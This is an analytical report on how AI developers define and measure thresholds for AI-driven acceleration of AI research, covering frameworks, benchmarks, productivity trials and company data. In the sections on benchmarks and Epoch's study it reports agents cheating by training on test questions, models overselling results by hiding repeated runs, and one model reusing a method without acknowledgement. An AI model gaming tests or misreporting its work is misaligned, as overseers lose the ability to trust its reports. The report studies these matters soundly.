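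The ratings and the usage figures can therefore both be right, if "intern" and "mid-career engineer" are two levels on the same scale. OpenAI does not make this argument, and *Research acceleration* does not relate the figures to High. Each rating also applies to one model, while the usage figures combine all the agents that researchers ran. OpenAI had placed extra restrictions on Astra on August 7, so earlier models probably did much of the work in mid-August. If so, models that OpenAI had rated below High were enough to produce that level of use.

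By then OpenAI's daily practice looked much like laboratory B's, although the company had not reached the first level of its formal measure of self-improvement and published no estimate of how much faster it was moving. Kahn notes that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in a separate post at the same time about the dangers of accelerating progress and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

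### The May 2026 critique of Critical

The May 2026 forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three main complaints about the Critical level: it is met too late, OpenAI alone judges whether it has been met, and nobody can measure it.

On timing, the post dismisses the leading indicator because it applies only once a model is already better at AI research than the best humans. It then estimates that the lagging indicator would allow about three years' worth of progress before it is met, assuming "several months" means six. Six months at five times the usual pace gives the two and a half years worked out above, but progress made while the pace was rising to fivefold would add to that, so three years is a fair estimate. If "several months" means three, the two and a half years would be halved. The post also contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's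 factor of two.

OpenAI measures against a fixed year, which complicates that contrast. If extra chips alone had cut the time between model generations from twenty weeks to ten, AI would have to make progress only another two and a half times faster to reach four weeks. Whether OpenAI would count this depends on how strictly it reads the requirement that the model "cause" the improvement. Anthropic can still declare its doubling based on a forecast, while OpenAI's lagging indicator requires months of observed progress.

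OpenAI could answer that High exists to give the earlier warning, and the post does not discuss High. That answer is reasonable for preparation, but once a company has passed High, no further level applies until Critical, even if the company is moving at three or four times its old pace.

The second complaint is that OpenAI certifies itself. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. SecureBio, a non-profit research group, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, took part in the biological tests. CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular took part in the cyber tests. The complaint still held in September. The GPT-6 Astra card reports work by SecureBio and Irregular, and tests by the UK institute of how easily the model could evade monitoring, but its self-improvement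 results come from OpenAI alone.

The most informative test uses bugs from confidential experiments, which makes it hard to publish. OpenAI could still show it to a trusted evaluator. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 version calls for outside evaluation only when OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it. Under the 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

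The text supports the third complaint best. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to decide when two steps between models are equivalent, or specify the number of months. A generation could run from one release to the next or from one finished training run to the next, and under either definition a company that released more often in smaller steps would appear to speed up. OpenAI also attaches no benchmark to the leading indicator.

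The post also suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within measurement error. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how quickly pre-training algorithms become more efficient, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. But the top of that range is only about three times the bottom, so a fivefold change would stand out. The post is more convincing when it notes that recent gains have come from post-training, where measurement is less precise. A doubling would be much harder to distinguish from measurement error. Lowering the factor from five to two, as Anthropic has done, would make the threshold apply sooner but also make it harder to confirm.

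As a remedy, the post proposes that an independent body run the test and that development halt once a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, exceeds two months. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference without AI, though the post concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary. This test would be more concrete than OpenAI's wording, but it measures only what a model can do on its own. A company might multiply its pace of research using models that can handle only a few days of work at a time, if enough people directed them. No one in the comments defends OpenAI's threshold. One commenter wants an immediate halt, and a reply argues that a future red line is politically easier to accept.

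### The promised rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. It did so because, during testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as deployment. It cited rapid progress in its internal research as a further reason for urgency, but proposed no change to the self-improvement levels.

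The two self-improvement definitions date from April 2025, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023. OpenAI published another framework in May 2026, before the announcement, explaining how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

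OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement scheme by early December 2026. Its November 17 card for GPT-6.2 still used the same tracked categories and two levels, so GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High under a scheme that OpenAI had said three months earlier it would change.

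## How do Google DeepMind and other developers define the threshold?

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two Critical Capability Levels for AI research. One concerns the pace of AI progress, and the other concerns whether a model could replace a research team. Unlike OpenAI's High level, neither depends on how much help each researcher gets. Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Both AI research levels are in version 3.1 of the framework, which the company published on April 17, 2026 and appears not to have replaced.

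- **ML R&D acceleration level 1.** A model reaches this level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rates as a result.
- **ML R&D automation level 1.** A model reaches this level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable all-inclusive cost.

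Google DeepMind has two thresholds for machine learning research and development (ML R&D). The first is an outcome threshold, and the second is a substitution threshold. Google DeepMind called them "uplift" and "autonomy" until September 2025, and the new names fit the definitions better.

### A level that depends on use

A model reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration level when someone has used it to speed up AI development and progress has sped up as a result. The February 2025 version of the framework also covered models that could cause such a speedup, whether or not anyone had used them that way. Google DeepMind dropped that part of the definition in version 3.0, along with the numerical example.

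| Version | Could a model qualify before anyone used it? | Pace required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Yes | Significantly faster, for example triple the pace of algorithmic progress |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Yes | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example double the pace of AI progress |
| 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) | No | Substantially faster than historical rates |

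The change from triple to double may have left the threshold unchanged. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain a year, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress exactly doubles the pace of overall AI progress.

Version 3.0 no longer gave a number for "substantially". Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in that version, but this level became less precise. The best guide to the word's meaning is probably the example of doubling given alongside it seven months earlier. By that standard, laboratory B, where people direct the research and AI has doubled its pace, would reach the acceleration level. If the pace had risen by only half, the answer would depend on what Google DeepMind means by "substantially". There is some case for leaving the number out, since nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely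 enough to tell a speedup of 1.9 from one of 2.1. But a company could keep a number as an example, as Google DeepMind had done, without claiming that precision.

Google DeepMind also removed the dates from the baseline, which had been 2020–2024. "Historical rates" could now mean the years before AI contributed much to research, or the recent past. If progress gets 20 percent faster every year, its pace will slightly more than double in four years, but a company that compares each year with the one before would see only a 20 percent increase. The earlier baseline ruled out this year-to-year comparison because its dates were fixed.

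Dropping the word "can" may matter more than dropping the number. If Google trained a model that could double the pace of AI research, but kept it from its researchers while investigating a safety problem, the model would not reach the acceleration level because nobody had used it to accelerate anything. But a thief who stole its weights could use it immediately, and theft is the danger Google DeepMind stresses when it recommends strong security for models at this level. The model might reach the automation level instead, but only if it could replace a whole team.

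The definition also fits poorly with the timing of Google DeepMind's risk reviews. The company promises to review the risks before a model at either research level goes into high-risk internal deployment, which it says can include automating AI research. But a model can reach the acceleration level only after it has already sped up research, and at Google this would mostly happen through internal use. Two other parts of the framework could bring the review forward. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to show when a model may reach that level before the next assessment. It also has a lower "tracked" level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it cannot rule out their undermining human control. Models at the tracked level get periodic reviews that take internal use into account. But this level concerns evading oversight, and the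 framework has no tracked level for a moderate speedup in research.

It may also be hard to tell which model has crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come more from "systems of models integrated with workflows" than from a model alone. If progress doubled over a year in which researchers used three successive models, each might have contributed, and perhaps none would have been enough without the software and working habits built around it. The framework has no rule for deciding how much of the speedup to attribute to each model. The threshold does exclude a speedup that comes entirely from buying more chips, because the faster progress has to result from using the model.

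### A level that depends on ability

By contrast, a model reaches the automation level once it can do the work, even if Google never replaces anyone. The level now covers the work of a team instead of the whole research pipeline.

"Any team" most naturally means every team, so a model would remain below the level if there were even one team it could not replace. The phrase could also mean at least one team. A model might be able to run a group that maintains training software long before it could run the group that decides how to design the next flagship model. Such a model would have reached the level on the second reading but still be well short of it on the first. The first reading fits better with Google DeepMind's fear that a stolen model at this level could quickly lead to far more powerful ones.

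The cost condition is tighter than Anthropic's, which accepts anything within a factor of five. If a team costs $10 million a year, a model that did the same work for $12 million would presumably count as approximately comparable, while one that cost $40 million would not. "All-inclusive" suggests that the comparison covers everything needed to do the work, such as the chips the model runs on as well as researchers' salaries, though Google DeepMind does not list what it includes.

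Neither of the invented laboratories clearly reaches this level. Laboratory A's AI runs the whole cycle without people, but does it badly and at greater expense. In laboratory B, people still do part of each team's job by setting goals and approving large experiments. A team can still be fully automated if the people directing it are outside the team. Google would reach the automation level if models did everything inside its teams, even if executives still made the most important decisions, such as what each team should achieve, how to divide chips between teams and what to release.

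### Google's own pace as evidence

For most dangerous capabilities, outsiders may get more out of a model than the developer's testers did. A terrorist group might spend months trying to get a model's help with a weapon, while the company's evaluators have a few weeks. Developers therefore try to test conservatively.

Google DeepMind argues in a note to the framework that AI research is different because the company does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does. So when it decides whether a model is near either research level, it may consider how much AI is accelerating its own work as well as test results.

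This makes sense for the acceleration level, which concerns what has already happened. A benchmark can show that a model writes good experimental code, but not that the company is discovering better training methods faster. Google can also see how long its projects take, how many experiments its researchers run and which steps they have handed to agents. Outside evaluators have this information only if Google shares it.

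The argument is less reliable for judging what a model could do outside Google. Google might put as much total effort into AI research as anyone and still get less out of a particular model than a rival would, for example because its security rules keep agents away from sensitive code or because its researchers are slow to change their habits. Its own figures would then understate what the model could do elsewhere, as they would if Google were short of chips. Slow progress inside Google is therefore better evidence that a model has not reached the acceleration level than that it would be harmless if stolen.

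The note also permits Google DeepMind to use this information but does not require it to collect or publish particular figures. In version 3.0 the company added that it might base the alert threshold for the research levels on its own progress instead of on test scores. The note in version 3.1 omits that sentence, but the general description of alert thresholds now allows the company to use expert assessments and "other sources of information" for every kind of risk, so it still seems to have that option.

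All of this leaves much to the company's judgement, and Google DeepMind acknowledges in the framework that its assessments will often be partly subjective. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the April update an improvement overall but finds its new section on governance thin, and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. The objection is especially strong for the acceleration level, because an outsider disputing Google's conclusion would need data that only Google has and would then have to argue over a term with no numerical definition.

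### What Google has found in its models

Google DeepMind has not announced that any model has reached either research level. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro, then its most capable model, had not reached any of the framework's critical levels.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) contains a separate "holistic" assessment of AI research, alongside the usual assessment of the model against the critical levels. Its main findings were that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that some components of the work were becoming automated but people remained involved.

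"End-to-end" refers to the whole process of research. Agents can make one part of it much faster without changing the total time very much. Suppose a typical project takes 100 days, with 30 spent writing code, 50 waiting for experiments to run and 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, it takes three days and the project takes 73, a speedup of about 37 percent. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 70 days. To make the project twice as fast, AI would also have to reduce the time spent on experiments or decisions, or allow researchers to skip some of the experiments.

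The absence of a significant end-to-end speedup is evidence that Google DeepMind has not reached the acceleration level. Continued human involvement suggests that it has not reached the automation level either, but is not evidence about acceleration. If Google DeepMind had reported only that humans were still involved, readers could not have told whether it was in the position of laboratory B.

The first finding also does not establish how much Argon itself will speed up research. A company assessing a new model has little experience of using it, and the model's effect on the pace of research may take months to appear. Under the current definition, a model that has not yet accelerated research has not reached the level, so this delay is not a gap in the assessment. But the conclusion can go out of date, because Argon could reach the acceleration level without further training if Google's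 researchers learned to use it much more effectively over the following six months.

Google DeepMind placed this assessment in a chapter on loss of control because the April revision of its framework merged AI research and misalignment into one area of risk. The two are connected, since a model that does much of a company's research has many opportunities to undermine oversight. But the framework also lists misuse and "structural" risks among the dangers of faster AI research, and these would remain even if every model were perfectly obedient.

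### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories

Outside the three leading companies, definitions are less detailed and several frameworks have no AI research threshold.

Of the other developers' thresholds, Amazon's is the closest to those of the leading three. Its 2025 framework sets a critical threshold for automated AI research, which a model would reach if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon's examples of such risks are faster development of biological and other weapons and of methods for cyberattack. This is a substitution threshold with no limit on cost. A model that greatly accelerated research but still needed people to direct it would not reach it.

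Microsoft tracks AI research as part of a broader capability, "advanced autonomy", which is the ability to complete expert-level tasks without human help. This standard is more demanding than running without supervision, and laboratory A's models might fall short of it because of poor judgement. Microsoft does not consider how fast research is going.

Meta's 2025 framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, but has no threshold for AI research. xAI does not appear to have one either. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities under the company's framework in three areas: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also measures the model's behaviour for signs of loss of control. None of these measures would identify a model that doubled the speed of xAI's research while behaving well.

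METR's survey, which predates the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, includes Naver, from South Korea, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, but no developer from mainland China. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the most developed Chinese framework from that period in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. The laboratory uses "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, and its tests cover "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D". The concern is research that escapes human control, so this is mainly an autonomy test. None of the models the laboratory tested in 2025 crossed even the yellow line for this risk, though those models are now well behind the frontier.

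| Developer | What the framework covers | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | Use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster | Outcome |
| Google DeepMind, automation level | A model can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost | Substitution |
| Amazon | A model can replace researchers and fully automate frontier AI development | Substitution, with no cost condition |
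| Microsoft | A model can do expert-level tasks, including AI research, without help | Autonomy |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI research that runs outside human control | Mainly autonomy |
| Meta | No AI research threshold | None |
| xAI | No AI research threshold | None |

Google DeepMind is the only developer in this table with an outcome threshold, and none of them has an uplift threshold like OpenAI's High. This may be partly because of how companies identify risks. Most frameworks began with the question of what a malicious user could do with a model, which leads to weapons, hacking and manipulation. The danger from faster AI research comes largely from what a developer does with its own model for ordinary commercial reasons, so it doesn't fit easily into a list of possible attackers and their methods.

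## How well can tests and company data show that a threshold is near?

Four kinds of evidence can help a company judge whether a threshold has been reached: a model's results on research tasks it does alone, surveys and trials of people who work with AI, records of how much research work AI does, and the trend in a capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Tasks a model does alone suit substitution thresholds best, because they test whether it can do a researcher's job. Trials of people working with AI suit uplift thresholds, and a capability index comes closest to what an outcome threshold describes. Records of AI's share of the work produce the most striking numbers but don't match any of these thresholds.

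### Tasks for a model working alone

In a research-engineering benchmark, a model does a piece of AI research that a program can grade. One example is PostTrainBench, which OpenAI adapted for one of its own tests. An agent (a model that can run commands and use software tools) has a limited time to improve a small language model that has had only its basic training. The agent gathers or writes training examples, launches training runs, and uses the results to decide what to change. When time runs out, a program asks the small model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers.

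Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in *ImportAI 449* that the untouched small models averaged 7.5 percent and that Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent at the time, raised that average to 23.2 percent. Human teams at the laboratories that made the small models had reached 51.1 percent. Opus 4.6 achieved about 36 percent of the human gain, compared with about 6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Some agents cheated by loading the test questions and training on them, so a high score is weak evidence until someone has checked how the agent got it.

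A benchmark is saturated once the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. This has happened quickly in AI research. In CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce the results of published studies from their code and data. The best score rose from 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025, according to *AI R&D Automation*, an unsigned summary of such results. On SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9 percent. Benchmarks also contain errors, as Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 455*, so the last few points may reflect mistakes in the test more than ability.

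METR's test of time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, also now has too few hard tasks. METR found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what the tasks could measure. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* cites this result but concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

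Benchmarks saturate before models can do the corresponding jobs partly because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that developers sometimes train models to the test, and that designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than models from people. In October 2026, Epoch AI graded models on its staff's regular work by the standard it applies to employees, and the leading models averaged 65 percent.

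Failure on a benchmark is therefore more informative than success. A model that can't finish a few hours of engineering work almost certainly can't replace a researcher, and Anthropic based its 2024 screening tasks on this reasoning. But passing the same test is very weak evidence of how much further a model has to go.

### Ruling out a threshold by judgement

Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4.5. In that model's system card, Anthropic already reported difficulty ruling out AI R&D-4, its old entry-level threshold, and it reported the same difficulty for Opus 4.6. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports assess the risk that a model will secretly work against the company. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required a written case about much the same risk, so Anthropic was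 doing some of the work the threshold required without declaring that the threshold had been met. This was a sensible way to handle a borderline case, because less depended on correctly judging whether the model had crossed the threshold.

By April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the threshold had changed to replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. The system card relied heavily on staff members' experience with the model. They had used it extensively and looked for parts of their work that it could automate, and Anthropic concluded that it did not seem close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.

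In the first weeks of use, people at Anthropic made several claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it first appeared or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is good evidence against substitution but much weaker evidence against acceleration, because a model that reliably carries out other people's ideas would help a researcher who has more ideas than time to pursue them. Anthropic also acknowledged that following up only positive claims introduced some bias, and contributions that nobody noticed would not have been checked.

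Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up against the human's in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The increase is notable, but humans are most likely to choose badly at difficult points, so Claude might compare less well on more ordinary decisions.

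By mid-July, the harder question for Anthropic was how much AI was speeding up its research. In its August Risk Report, the company said the speedup was significant, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

### Whole research projects

Two independent studies in 2026 gave agents something closer to a complete research project. In the first, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for improving a language model after its main training run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

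GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance.

Both models presented their results as better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and reported the best scores, which can make a useless method look helpful because results vary by chance. Fable 5's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up did not mention them at all. Misleading reports also affect speed, because an agent saves less time if a person has to check every result.

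Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so implementing the idea was also difficult.

The comparison is demanding because SDPO is a success that people chose to publish. Most human ideas for new training methods presumably fail, and a researcher working alone with the same chips might also have found nothing. Because the study asks for the rediscovery of only one method, it cannot show how often an agent would succeed where a typical researcher would.

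In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect shifts in the data given to a model that works with tables. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, a separate budget for chips and full access to the web. The human researchers then graded the agent's papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

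They gave the two papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all of the engineering, including setting up rented chips, fixing crashes and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, but this did not happen. Instead, the agents lacked judgement. In the project on personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. A reviewing agent rejected every draft, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when it attempted one of the questions with different software, although it used up its money in just over two days.

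Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, they released the reviews for both papers and the detailed logs for one. The agents' own reviewers had also raised many of the same objections as the human graders.

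Epoch's result for Fable 5 may be weak evidence about Anthropic's own position. Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues note, so the company's researchers may well have had a stronger model.

Both studies weigh against the idea that current models could replace research staff. They are much weaker evidence about how fast a company can do research with people in charge, because the researchers deliberately kept people out of the work. In the second study, the researchers judged the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong by abandoning those ideas too soon. A supervisor who checked in after five hours and said the experiment was too small might have rescued the project, and it would have taken very little time. Neither study measured what such a supervisor would add.

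It is also unclear how much frontier research depends on open-ended questions like these. Much of it may consist of improving a known score, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but do not claim to know the answer. If most progress comes from that kind of work, AI could greatly speed up research while still failing at conference papers.

### People working with AI

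The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign which tasks people do with AI and which they do without it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI.

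The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI felt like 80 minutes with it but took 119. The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown itself is out of date. The gap between the felt and the measured effect remains relevant, because companies still rely on what their staff report.

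In February, METR (2026) published the most recent controlled evidence, from a second trial that began in August 2025. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. Those ten now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), which means they worked about 1.2 times as fast. The new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

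METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, so the trial missed the kind of task on which AI helps most. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also made recruitment harder. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

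These problems get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. OpenAI's High level uses a 2024 baseline, so a trial of it would need researchers willing to go back to working as they did then. Open-source developers are also only a rough stand-in for AI researchers, who spend more of their time waiting for experiments.

Companies can ask their staff instead. According to the news site TokenFeed, 130 Anthropic employees estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, although Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower. If they overestimated by the same proportion as the developers in 2025, the true figure would be about 2.7. But those developers were different people using much weaker tools, so their error is only a rough guide to how wrong a survey can be.

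Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much faster AI progress was moving. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through its researchers' productivity would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold on the survey's figure. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. It suggests that a doubling would need only about a fivefold speedup of everyone's work, and that a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eightfold.

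These estimates lead to very different conclusions from the same survey. The last column below assumes that every doubling of productivity multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor.

| Estimate | Productivity needed to double progress | Pace of progress if staff are four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.3 times |
| AI Futures Project model | About 8 times | 1.6 times |
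| Redwood Research | About 5 times | 1.8 times |

Anthropic estimates that a fourfold productivity gain leaves it far from its threshold. Redwood Research estimates that such a gain would put Anthropic close to the threshold, and takes this as a reason to doubt that the gain is really fourfold. They disagree mostly about how much a shortage of chips holds back researchers who work faster, and productivity surveys can't resolve that.

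### Counting the work that AI does

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems and that its engineers shipped around eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years earlier. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports both figures and the doubts of critics who saw the company's warnings partly as business strategy.

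AI makes code so easy to produce that people ask for code they would never have bothered to write. If engineers ship eight times as much code as before and write 20 percent of it themselves, they write 1.6 times as much by hand as they used to. At 10 percent, they write 0.8 times as much. On these numbers, much of Claude's code seems to have added to what people wrote rather than replaced it, and a good part of that extra code may be worth little. Redwood Research similarly guessed in 2025 that engineers whose AI wrote 90 percent of their code would probably be less than twice as productive.

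Anthropic's later measure covers research as well as code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies report how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their chips. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

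The word "led" comes from a scale Epoch AI proposed, which resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. It runs from level 0, where AI takes no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5. More than 90 percent was at the level of collaboration or above, so for roughly two thirds of the work Claude was a substantial partner but did not lead.

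IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, sets out how Anthropic arrived at the number:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
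4. A separate instance of Claude assigned the level of automation.

The company's own model therefore both gathered the evidence and graded it. Models in Epoch's study oversold their own work, which is some reason for caution. Relying on written records could also favour AI, because an agent logs every command, while a researcher who decides over lunch to drop a project may leave no trace. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26 percent figure, because a steady bias in the grading would affect both months. But if agents have been leaving fuller records over time, that could explain part of the rise.

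The percentage also does not show how much faster research goes. If it measured shares of working time and Claude's 26 percent took no time, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, assuming nothing else changed. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising agents takes time and the tasks Claude leads may not be the ones that delay a project.

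Hours of agent work have a similar weakness, because they can keep rising after people have stopped being able to use the results. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. OpenAI's ratio that month was about three to one, though the two companies may not count in the same way. Even non-technical staff would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents produced, and many had started building tools to keep track of it.

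The same research contains better evidence of a real gain. Wilmers and colleagues followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the gain did not come just from Anthropic hiring more productive people. But the output was code, sales and contracts, none of which measures progress in AI.

### The trend across models

A capability index measures what research work produces, which avoids the problem of counting the work itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a common scale, so anyone can plot the best score at each date and see whether the line is getting steeper. If the best score rises twice as fast as before, capabilities are improving twice as fast, at least on the abilities the tests cover.

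A trend line does not show why progress sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, nearly double the previous rate. METR's time horizon began to grow 40 percent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. People developed those methods when AI could do little research by itself. A threshold based only on the slope would therefore nearly have been met in 2024 because of a human discovery.

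To estimate how much of a speedup came from AI, an analyst has to subtract the estimated contributions of human researchers and additional chips. In a July note on measuring agents, METR (2026) cites the Mythos Preview system card as an attempt to do this, and adds that any such measure lags behind events. A better training method can't raise a model's score until it has been used to train one. If researchers find the method in January and the next large training run ends in June, the measure won't reflect it for at least five months.

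An index also depends on a small number of leading models, so one unusually large model can temporarily distort the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic put recent progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to establish whether the rate had doubled.

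### One summer, measured in different ways

The independent tests from the summer of 2026, taken on their own, made AI look a long way from doing research, while the counts of code and agent hours, taken on their own, could make research at Anthropic look several times as fast as before. Anthropic's estimate fell between the two: it put the speedup in July as significant but less than twofold.

An invented case shows how all three could be true. A researcher starts six agents on Monday, each on a different idea, and each runs for as many hours as she works. Five reach dead ends. The sixth produces a result that lets her finish a week's work in three days, about 1.7 times as fast as she would alone. A benchmark that ran the same agents without her would record one success in six, or perhaps none if she was the one who recognised which result was worth keeping. The company's usage log would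 show six hours of agent work for every hour of hers.

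## How did Anthropic come to declare its threshold met in November 2026?

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company from inside and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On November 10, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met. Most of the public evidence comes from METR, but Anthropic based its declaration on its own unpublished forecasts.

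### Two versions of the August report

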